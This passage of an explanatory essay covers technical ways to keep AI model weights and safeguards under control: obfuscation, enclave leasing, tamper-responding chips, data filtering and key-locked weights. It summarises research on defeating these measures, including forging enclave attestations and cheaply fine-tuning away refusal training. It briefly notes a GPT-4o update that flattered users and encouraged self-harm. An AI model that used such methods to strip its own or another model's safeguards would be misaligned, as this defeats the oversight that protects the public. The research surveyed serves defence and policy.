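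The developer would also have to be careful about what it decrypted. A dishonest operator could have the machine copy out some encrypted weights, then submit them for decryption as if they were the model's answer. To rule this out, the developer would need proof that the output came from running the model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) describes cryptographic techniques that produce such proofs, but generating them would take still more computation.

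### Scrambling the program

Software companies often obfuscate their programs, making the code hard to understand without changing what it does. In practice this only slows people down until they give up, according to *Cryptographic obfuscation and ‘unhackable’ software* (2014). Cryptographers wanted a form of obfuscation that they could prove was secure.

Ideally, a scrambled program would reveal nothing except its outputs. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010), the full version of a 2001 paper, calls this a "virtual black box". Someone who has the scrambled code can efficiently work out only what they could also have worked out by sending inputs to the original program and looking at the outputs. If a developer could scramble a model and its checks together in this way, an operator could run the combined program but could not separate the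 model from the checks.

Barak and colleagues proved that no method can achieve this for every program. A simplified version of the argument uses a program *P* that contains three long random numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*:

- If the input is *a*, *P* outputs *b*.
- If the input is the text of a program that turns *a* into *b*, *P* outputs *c*.
- For any other input, *P* outputs nothing.

Someone who can only send inputs to *P* has practically no chance of guessing *a*. Without knowing *a* or *b*, she also cannot write a program that turns *a* into *b*, so she gets no output and *c* stays secret. But if she has the code of *P*, scrambled in any way that preserves what it does, she can run it with its own text as the input. That text is a program that turns *a* into *b*, so the output is *c*. Better scrambling would not help, because this method depends only on what the program does.

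The result rules out a universal scrambler, even one that has unlimited computing time or whose output programs occasionally make mistakes. Under widely believed assumptions, it also holds for some very simple programs, including shallow networks of threshold units, which are close relatives of neural networks. It does not show that any particular useful program is impossible to scramble. *P* was designed so that even its scrambled code would reveal what scrambling is meant to hide, and Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived". A language model may not have this weakness, but nobody has a practical, provably secure way to scramble one.

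Cryptographers have since achieved a weaker goal in theory, called indistinguishability obfuscation, as Slashdot's *Computer Scientists Achieve 'Crown Jewel' of Cryptography* reports. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can tell which of them a scrambled version came from. This does not by itself guarantee that a model's weights stay hidden, and the known constructions are much too slow for billions of weights.

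Even if a perfect scrambler existed, the operator could still copy the scrambled program whole, give it to friends and restore an old copy at any time. A limit of 1,000 answers would fail because a restored copy starts counting from zero. Requiring the developer's signature on every prompt could work, since checking a signature doesn't depend on a record of past use.

### Enclaves and attestation

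Chip makers offer a cheaper approach called an enclave, a part of the processor that keeps code and data secret even from the operator. In current servers, it is usually a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the rest of the system never receives. The chip maker guarantees the secrecy, though the operator still supplies the building and the electricity.

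The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, and the start-up Mithril Security used this to demonstrate model leasing in 2023. A "custodian" lends a model to a "borrower" who runs it on his own hardware. The custodian wants the weights to stay hidden, a reliable count of how much the borrower uses the model, and an off switch that the borrower cannot remove. On a current server, a lease could begin like this:

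1. The borrower starts the custodian's program inside an enclave. The program contains the checks but not the weights.
2. The custodian sends the enclave a fresh random number.
3. The processor computes a hash of the software it has loaded, adds the random number, and signs both with a secret key that the chip maker can vouch for. This signed statement is the attestation. The graphics processor (GPU), which does most of the model's arithmetic, produces a similar one.
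4. The custodian checks the signatures and compares the hash with that of the approved program.
5. If everything matches, the custodian sends the key to the weights through an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
6. The program decrypts the weights there and starts answering prompts.

If the borrower deletes a check from the program, the hash changes and he never receives the key. The random number stops him from reusing an old attestation, as it did with chip licences. The program can require a new permission every day, which serves as the off switch.

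The demonstration ran on Intel's general-purpose processors, which are slow for this kind of work, and the institute warned that the design still needed protection against some hardware attacks. Speed is no longer a serious obstacle. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared the same workloads with and without protection on a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 processors:

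| Workload | Loss of speed with protection |
| --- | --- |
| Running a model on one GPU, adapted software | Under 1% |
| Running a model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Running a model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Running a model with unadapted software or poor settings | 30–40% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The arithmetic inside the GPU runs at nearly full speed. The slowdown comes from encrypting data passing between chips. For example, each command from the main processor to the GPU took about 12 millionths of a second longer. In one test, software that sent 181 separate commands for each step became 2.4 times slower, but bundling them into a single command reduced the slowdown to 4%.

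Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential computing company, though they write that Nvidia reports similar figures. They measured how much the protection slows a model and assumed that it is strong. A 3% loss, compared with a 10,000-fold slowdown, makes enclaves the only one of these approaches that a company could use for a large model today.

### Attacks for 50 euros and 1,000 dollars

In September 2025, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham announced Battering RAM, an attack on both Intel and AMD enclaves. It requires brief physical access to a server and a device that costs less than 50 euros. It exposes data that the enclave should protect and leaves no trace. The researchers say an attacker could gain access through data centre maintenance staff or government surveillance. The weakness is in the hardware, so a software update cannot easily fix it.

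A month later a second group announced another physical attack, which works on newer servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *TEE.fail* that their equipment cost less than 1,000 dollars, which hobbyists can afford, whereas earlier work had put the price at about 170,000 dollars. They extracted the secret keys that fully patched Intel machines use to sign attestations.

This is worse than a leak from a single enclave, because an attacker with such a key can sign an attestation for a machine that has no working enclave. The custodian in a model lease would see a valid signature and the right hash, and would give the borrower the key to the weights. Chuang and colleagues also passed off an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. They could then run unprotected GPU workloads while the checks showed that Nvidia's confidential computing was on. The Nvidia chip's guarantee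 depended on the Intel processor beside it, so the attack did not need to break the Nvidia chip itself. Earlier that year, O'Gara and colleagues had warned that attackers who cannot breach a chip may still find a weakness where it connects to other parts.

Intel's reply, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists three generations of server processors to which the researchers had extended their work, and says that the research does not change the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD takes the same view, according to Chuang and colleagues. The companies promise protection from malicious software and other customers on the same server, but leave physical security to whoever runs the data centre.

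The researchers object that many people use enclaves because they do not want to trust the operator. One service that Chuang and colleagues attacked relies on enclaves for this reason and handles millions of dollars in cryptocurrency transactions a month. Bruce Schneier (2025) agrees in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against." Intel's position is consistent, but not all sellers and buyers of the technology have adopted it. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid still listed people with physical access among the threats that confidential computing removes.

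How well an enclave contains a model depends on who operates the machine. If a developer rents servers from a reputable cloud company, an enclave protects against other tenants, remote intruders and most of the cloud company's own staff. But if the developer leases a model to a customer it does not trust, the customer has the physical access that Intel excludes from its threat model. Anderson's 1972 reference monitor had the same gap, because it also assumed a physically secure machine.

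Existing processors still had no fix when Chuang and colleagues presented their results at a conference in 2026. Intel had told them that it could not fix the relevant part of current chips with an update, and the researchers expected such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Several services that rely on enclaves now check that a machine is in a secure cloud data centre, or accept only particular processors whose location they know. These precautions are sensible, but they replace trust in the chip with trust in the people who guard it.

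### Locks that notice tampering

Some defenders of hardware restrictions propose new hardware rather than relying on today's enclaves. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called FlexHEG, which puts each AI chip into a sealed enclosure with a second, smaller processor. The smaller processor monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip and can encrypt it, sign statements about it or block it. It could, for instance, allow a model to run only on approved machines and only with its safeguards in place. The design would be public so that rival states could check it for back doors.

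A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector afterwards that somebody has opened it, like a seal on nuclear material. A tamper-responding enclosure detects the attempt, for example through a fine mesh of wires in its walls, and erases the secret keys before the intruder gets any further. Some versions also destroy the chip. A battery keeps the sensors working if the owner cuts the power.

Such enclosures have protected small cryptographic devices for decades. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) counted four such products with the highest American security rating and knew of no public report of anyone breaking one, although an older IBM device had failed. AI chips are harder to enclose. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and the enclosure has to let that heat out through its walls without giving attackers a way in. Technicians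 also need to replace faulty parts, and any false alarm could ruin an expensive chip.

Expectations about how much these enclosures can withstand have come down. An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), required that nobody be able to bypass the checks without destroying the device, however sophisticated the tampering. That same month, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, said it was unclear whether states could defeat the best enclosures, and described the easier goal of making each break-in too expensive to be worthwhile. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought states probably could defeat them, at an unknown cost per device.

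In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, this time writing alone, proposes another design that needs no box. It would scatter thousands of small security circuits through the chip. Each one checks licences independently and also performs a minor but necessary task, such as passing data left or right. If its licence runs out, it stops doing that task and the chip's results become useless. Someone attacking a computer usually needs to succeed only once, but here they would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the chip around them.

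Ten thousand of these circuits, at 40,000 transistors each, would use 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. But identical circuits would share any mistake in their design, just as copies of a model fail together, so Petrie suggests using several different designs. The issuer could guard against theft of the signing key by dividing it so that several organisations have to cooperate to issue a licence. This arrangement could also restrict a developer that owned the chips but held only one share of the key.

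These are proposals, and chips take years to replace. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to get such hardware into all the leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for the most advanced models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is more doubtful, and expects security features on AI chips to have unfixable flaws unless there is a major effort, which might include replacing millions of chips. It therefore also considers separate devices that only verify what the AI chips are doing, which engineers could design for security without slowing them down.

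Even perfect hardware could not detect what a calculation is for, as Petrie and colleagues acknowledge. The Pentagon and Anthropic could have used FlexHEG to settle in advance that nobody may switch Claude off or modify it, but not to forbid autonomous strikes, unless the calculations for a strike were recognisably different from those for ordinary intelligence work. A state that can make its own advanced chips can also make some without the extra processor.

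### One machine or a hundred thousand

Whether an imperfect lock is good enough depends on how many machines the operator has to break. Suppose defeating the lock costs 10,000 dollars per chip. Training one of the most advanced models takes more than 100,000 chips, so doing it without permission would cost the operator more than a billion dollars extra. But Mistral's finished model of 675 billion weights runs on eight chips, so the lock would add at most 80,000 dollars to the cost of stealing it. In a lease, breaking a single machine may be enough to steal the model, because all the machines receive the same weights.

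Inspections have the same asymmetry. Imagine a data centre with 10,000 sealed chips, of which inspectors examine 30 at random. If the operator has opened 1,000 of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

1 − (1 − 1,000/10,000)^30 ≈ 96%

If the operator has opened only one, the chance is 0.3%. Seals and inspections can therefore make it very hard to misuse a large fleet in secret, but they give little protection against one careful theft. The seals must also show damage reliably, because an attack like Battering RAM leaves no trace on an ordinary server.

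Petrie's security circuits suit the first of these tasks. Their stated aim is to prevent anyone, mainly a secret project with a billion-dollar budget, from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. They would not stop someone with a few unlocked chips from running a stolen model.

Physical protection can also help by delaying attackers. Closed models are only about four months ahead of the best downloadable ones, so protection that held for a year could preserve most of a model's commercial value, as copy protection does for a new game. It would do less about a dangerous capability, which would still be dangerous a year later, although software companies could use the year to repair the flaws the model can find. But O'Gara and colleagues note that the longer chips stay in use, the longer adversaries have to look for a way around their security. They suggest varying the design from chip to chip, so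 that an attack on one design does not work on the others.

The threat of discovery deters only operators who mind being discovered. A company would lose its licence, and a state that had signed a treaty might lose the other side's cooperation. A government that openly seizes a foreign developer's data centre has no reason to care about broken seals. It will get the weights unless the machines erase their keys before its engineers can stop them.

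## What survives when the weights are released

Anyone who has usable weights, whether from a seized data centre or a public download, can run them without the developer's classifiers, account checks and gate. Any restriction that remains has to be in the weights.

Alignment is in the weights, so it is released with them, but the new owner can change it. Developers give a model its values by adjusting the weights, and the new owner can adjust them again. Suppose the invoice company's administrator downloads a model that its developer trained to refuse to forge invoices. The administrator can fine-tune it on examples in which it complies. This takes far less work than the original training, because the model can already produce invoices and the fine-tuning only has to remove the refusal. A claim that the original model is aligned does not cover the fine-tuned one.

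*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. Many people now do this or download the results. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed the safeguards, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

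### Training against tampering

Developers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, for example by simulating attacks during training. Their inventors often report that these defences withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but outside testers usually defeat them within several hundred. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) introduces a common test to replace such conflicting figures.

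They tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five versions of one Llama model that other researchers had hardened. They tampered with each in nine ways, ranging from harmless further training to deliberate removal of safeguards, and used a program to search for the most damaging settings. One measure scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers. The other was a general exam, on which the model's score could fall by no more than a tenth. Without this condition, one model's exam score fell from 59% to 18%. A model damaged that badly may agree to a harmful request but be unable to give a useful answer.

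Every model failed under attack, with the worst attack on each raising its harm score above 0.74. For undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the worst scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. The best of the five hardened versions lowered the worst score by 0.12, but hardening had already cut its exam score from about 0.45 to 0.18. In a smaller trial, a Llama model with 70 billion weights reached a harm score of 0.93, so greater size did not seem to help.

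Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Some worked against a much weaker attack that used little training and only 2% harmful examples. One lowered the harm score in that test from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence could protect an honest customer whose training data contains a few bad examples, but an owner who wants to remove the safeguard can train for longer.

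### Knowledge the model never had

All these defences suppress knowledge instead of removing it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing documents before training would give longer-lasting protection. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

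The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions about the removed subject, and about as well on everything else. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on scientific texts about that subject. The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid one of those added safeguards, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

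A model trained on filtered data can still use a dangerous passage if somebody puts it in the prompt. An added safeguard reduced this problem, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. This weakness matters less when the person could have understood the passage unaided. Filtering also seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as producing abusive text, which a model can have without knowing any particular fact. It therefore cannot replace alignment training.

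O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not very much training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such run would cost about 50 dollars in computing. The training texts could cost more. The research data set behind these tests, including its exam questions, cost over 200,000 dollars to make, and O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on good training material.

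That obstacle disappears when the missing data is easy to get. Maiwald and colleagues trained models that predict protein sequences, leaving out viral proteins, whose sequences are available in public databases. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins and barely affected other tasks. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for at most about 80 dollars of processor time, even in the largest model, which had 3 billion weights. The cost was very low for the smallest models and rose with size, which suggests that filtering may last longer in larger models.

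Information that has both good and bad uses is hard to filter, but *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) still considers filtering safer than relying on what developers can add afterwards. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combines filtering with an extra training step after every 50 ordinary ones, which changes the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents.

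The experiment used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and measured how much medical text a model had to be trained on to match one trained on unfiltered data. At 1 billion weights, a model trained on filtered data needed about 100,000 tokens, while one with the extra suppression needed 2.1 million, about 20 times as many. In the smallest model, the extra suppression raised the requirement only threefold, so the method may work better at larger sizes. But 2.1 million tokens is only about 15 books' worth of text. These counts are not comparable with the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, because the models, subjects and definitions of recovery differ.

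### Easy to relearn

Even complete ignorance does not guarantee slow learning. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, prove this with a tiny model that has one weight, *a*. Its input *x* is either 1 or −1, the correct answer is *x*, and the model's answer is *ax*. Its developer releases it with *a* = 0, so it always answers 0 and reveals nothing about the correct answer. Its error is

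½(*a* − 1)²

The slope of this curve is −1 at *a* = 0, so a single training step of size 1 moves *a* to 1, and the model answers perfectly. The model did not contain the answer before this step, but its structure made the answer very easy to learn.

Rosati and colleagues also retested the *Deep Ignorance* models. A model's weights can be written in several equivalent ways that give identical answers but respond differently to training. Converting between them takes little compute. On the questions used to train it, the strictly filtered model reached 58.5% without a conversion and 69.3% with one, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model. On new questions, the converted model still trailed the unfiltered one, with 54% against 60%. The measured advantage of filtering therefore depends partly on whether the attacker converts the weights before training. The test used three runs and only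 293 training steps, so it does not show that filtering is worthless.

The safeguards can still be put in a rough order:

| Restriction | What it took to undo it in tests |
| --- | --- |
| Refusal training | As few as ten examples, for under 0.20 dollars |
| Unlearning | Several hundred steps or fewer |
| Training against tampering | Usually several hundred steps when outsiders ran the test |
| Filtered training data | Up to 10,000 steps, with about 50 dollars of computing plus the cost of the data |
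| Filtering with suppression during training | 20 times as much text as filtering alone, in a model with 1 billion weights |

New methods will change how much effort it takes to undo a model's safeguards, and the gap between unlearning and training against tampering is small. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so a developer can only hope to make doing so harder.

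### The cheapest route

How expensive it needs to be depends on what else is available. If *c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ are the costs of all the ways to get a capability, then a person who knows them all has to pay only

min(*c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ)

Suppose a developer wants to release a new model without making it easier to forge convincing invoices. The prices here are invented:

| Route | Cost in euros |
| --- | --- |
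| Remove the refusals from an older open model | 300 |
| Pay a human forger | 2,000 |
| Trick a closed model, using many accounts | 5,000 |
| Remove the new model's refusals, if it has only refusal training | 20 |
| Teach the new model to forge, if its developer filtered the data | 40,000 |

Before the release, a forger pays 300 euros. If the new model has only refusal training, the price falls to 20 euros. If its developer filtered the training data, the price stays at 300 euros because the new model is not the cheapest route. A better filter that raised the cost of using the new model to 80,000 euros would not change what the forger pays.

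If the older model could not forge invoices at all, the cheapest option before the release would be the human forger, at 2,000 euros. Releasing the new model with only refusal training would make forgery a hundred times cheaper, while releasing the filtered version would leave the price unchanged. Filtering is therefore most valuable for a model that could otherwise do something no other open model can. The benefit lasts only until another developer releases an equally capable model without filtering.

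OpenAI made a comparison of this kind in August 2025, described in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*. Staff fine-tuned the company's open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other open and closed models. The fine-tuned model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" risk level for biology. Testing the most dangerous version that staff could make is much more informative than testing the version people download. The result still depends on one team's methods and budget, and a later team may find a cheaper way to get further.

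### A key that rearranges the weights

All the restrictions so far apply to everyone who downloads the model. A developer who wants to give virologists more capabilities than the public could publish a version without the GRAM module for virology, but the virologists would then need extra weights. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Tiered Language Model, a single set of published weights that works in two ways.

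Anyone can run the weights as published and get the public version. A secret key lists pairs of components, in different layers of the model, that should swap places. Together these components hold about 5% of the weights. Somebody with the key makes the swaps and gets the private version, which has the same numbers in a different order and can do more. The developer cannot add this to a finished model, because swapping its parts would ruin it. Both arrangements have to be part of the training from the start, which has two stages:

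1. The training program teaches both arrangements to predict the same public text. The swappable 5% learn only from the keyed arrangement, while the other 95% learn from both. The public version therefore learns to depend less on the 5%.
2. The program freezes the 95% and trains the 5% on private data, in the keyed arrangement. It minimises *L* + *βR*, where *L* is the private version's error on that data, *R* measures how far the public version's predictions have moved, and *β* sets how much such movement counts.

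El Feghali and colleagues built models with 180 million and 650 million weights and used harmless skills in place of dangerous ones:

| Private skill | Weights in the model | With the key | Without the key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting Spanish text | 650 million | Improved steadily | Did not improve |
| Following instructions | 650 million | Share of comparisons won rose from about 50% to over 85% | Fell to about 15% |
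| Recalling 400 invented biographies | 180 million | Perfect | Zero |

Training both arrangements at every step would double the training compute. Training the keyed arrangement only every twentieth step adds about 5% and works nearly as well. The smaller model also needed about 6% more steps than an ordinary one to predict public text equally well.

The most important test gave an attacker the weights and half of the biographies, but not the key. The attacker fine-tuned the public version on that half, but after 100 passes through the data, the model still recalled none of the other biographies. Recall also stayed near zero when the attacker had part of the key, until that part exceeded 90%.

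This result is much better than those of earlier password schemes, in which a developer trained the model to hide a capability unless the prompt contained a secret phrase. El Feghali and colleagues describe work in which fine-tuning on a small number of examples brought the capability back without the phrase, because the password controlled only when the model showed it.

However, the biography test favours the lock. Nobody can work out one invented person's salary from another's, so an attacker who fails to open the lock has no other way to find the salary. But people can learn most dangerous capabilities from published material. In the same test, the locked model learned the attacker's half of the biographies about as fast as models that had never contained any biographies, so the lock did not stop an owner from training a capability from scratch. Anyone could likewise teach the public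 version Spanish from Spanish books. The scheme therefore looks more promising for protecting a company's secret records than for restricting virology.

A leaked key would also work permanently, because the developer cannot change which key unlocks the copies people have already downloaded. The key for the larger model is about 13 kilobytes, small enough to e-mail. An authorised user could make the swaps and publish the result, so that nobody else needed the key. By contrast, Anthropic can let a stolen access key expire within a week because the weights stay on its servers.

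El Feghali and colleagues gave no proof of security and tried only a few attacks. They found that training leaves traces that partly reveal the swappable components, but not how to swap them. Nobody knows yet whether the separation would hold in a model a thousand times larger.

Model locking is instead meant to make the whole model useless to anyone without a key. In *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) remove a small set of especially important weights and use them as the key. Without the key, one image-recognition model scored 1.02% on a test with 100 categories, about the same as guessing. Earlier locks often failed once somebody fine-tuned the model, leaving unauthorised users with up to 87% accuracy. Wang and colleagues avoid this by letting the owner update only the weights in the key.

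Such a lock could protect a developer against a thief who copies the files but not the key. It does not restrict a paying customer, who needs the key to use the model and, once they have it, has the whole model. Keeping the key in an enclave would help only as far as the enclave can withstand attacks by the machine's owner.

### The case for releasing weights

No known safeguard reliably survives publication, but Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that withholding a model's weights may move the risk elsewhere instead of reducing it. Only 39 countries host large public cloud data centres, and 30 of those have the processors that AI needs. For most other countries, a downloaded model is one of the few ways to run advanced AI without sending their data abroad. If they lose that option, Gomes expects them to depend more on foreign companies, turn to suppliers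 outside Western rules, or use AI unofficially where nobody can inspect it.

The evidence for this displacement is mixed. Smugglers responded to American export controls, moving at least $160 million worth of restricted chips in one case. Gomes also cites a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools, but those tools were publicly available. The survey therefore shows that staff ignore workplace bans, not what would happen if developers stopped publishing weights.

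A second argument is that closed models have the same weakness, because many developers let customers fine-tune a model on the developer's servers. The 0.20-dollar experiment used one of these services. But the developer of a closed model can inspect the training data, test the fine-tuned model and delete it. Attackers can disguise harmful data, as Hossain and colleagues note, but the developer at least has another chance to catch them.

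Casper and colleagues accept that open weights spread power more widely and let outsiders do safety research, but they worry that people can modify these models in any way, use them unobserved and keep copies indefinitely. In April 2025 OpenAI discovered that an update had made its closed GPT-4o model flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, so it restored the previous version. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Casper and colleagues suggest releasing models in stages, so that developers can look for problems while access is still limited.

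Gomes proposes keeping weights open and putting the restrictions in the chips instead, under international supervision similar to that for nuclear energy. Gomes notes that small models already run on ordinary computers, so this, like chip licences, would do little to restrict them.

An American developer that keeps its own model closed also can't stop people from using open Chinese models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that China has embraced open weights, and that researchers think this is narrowing the gap with the United States. The case for withholding weights is therefore strongest when a model has a dangerous capability that no open model has yet. The benefits of openness are easier to defend when a model adds nothing dangerous to what people can already download.

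### Somebody else's model

Harm may also come most easily from a model that no careful developer helped build. In *The second system problem*, the blogger dynomight imagines a smart and careful person who builds an AI that would never hurt anyone. A careless neighbour admires it, builds another without solving the safety problem, and causes a catastrophe. The first builder's success at alignment does not prevent this, and containing the first AI would not prevent it either, because access controls limit only the model they are applied to.

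One answer is to have the safe AI guard against the others, but dynomight objects that the usual safety measures would weaken the guardian. An AI that can only answer questions cannot intervene, and one in a sandbox cannot stop another AI from stealing nuclear launch codes. Letting the guardian control weapons and conduct constant surveillance would remove those limits, but people would then have to trust its values almost completely.

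The objection is weaker when the guardian has a large head start or far more computers than its opponent, since it can then accept some restrictions. Defenders can also prepare without giving any AI such powers. A reader of the essay proposed more work on tracking new pathogens and radioactive materials. Like repairing software flaws, this could reduce the damage from a dangerous model even if no one knows who built it or what its goals are.
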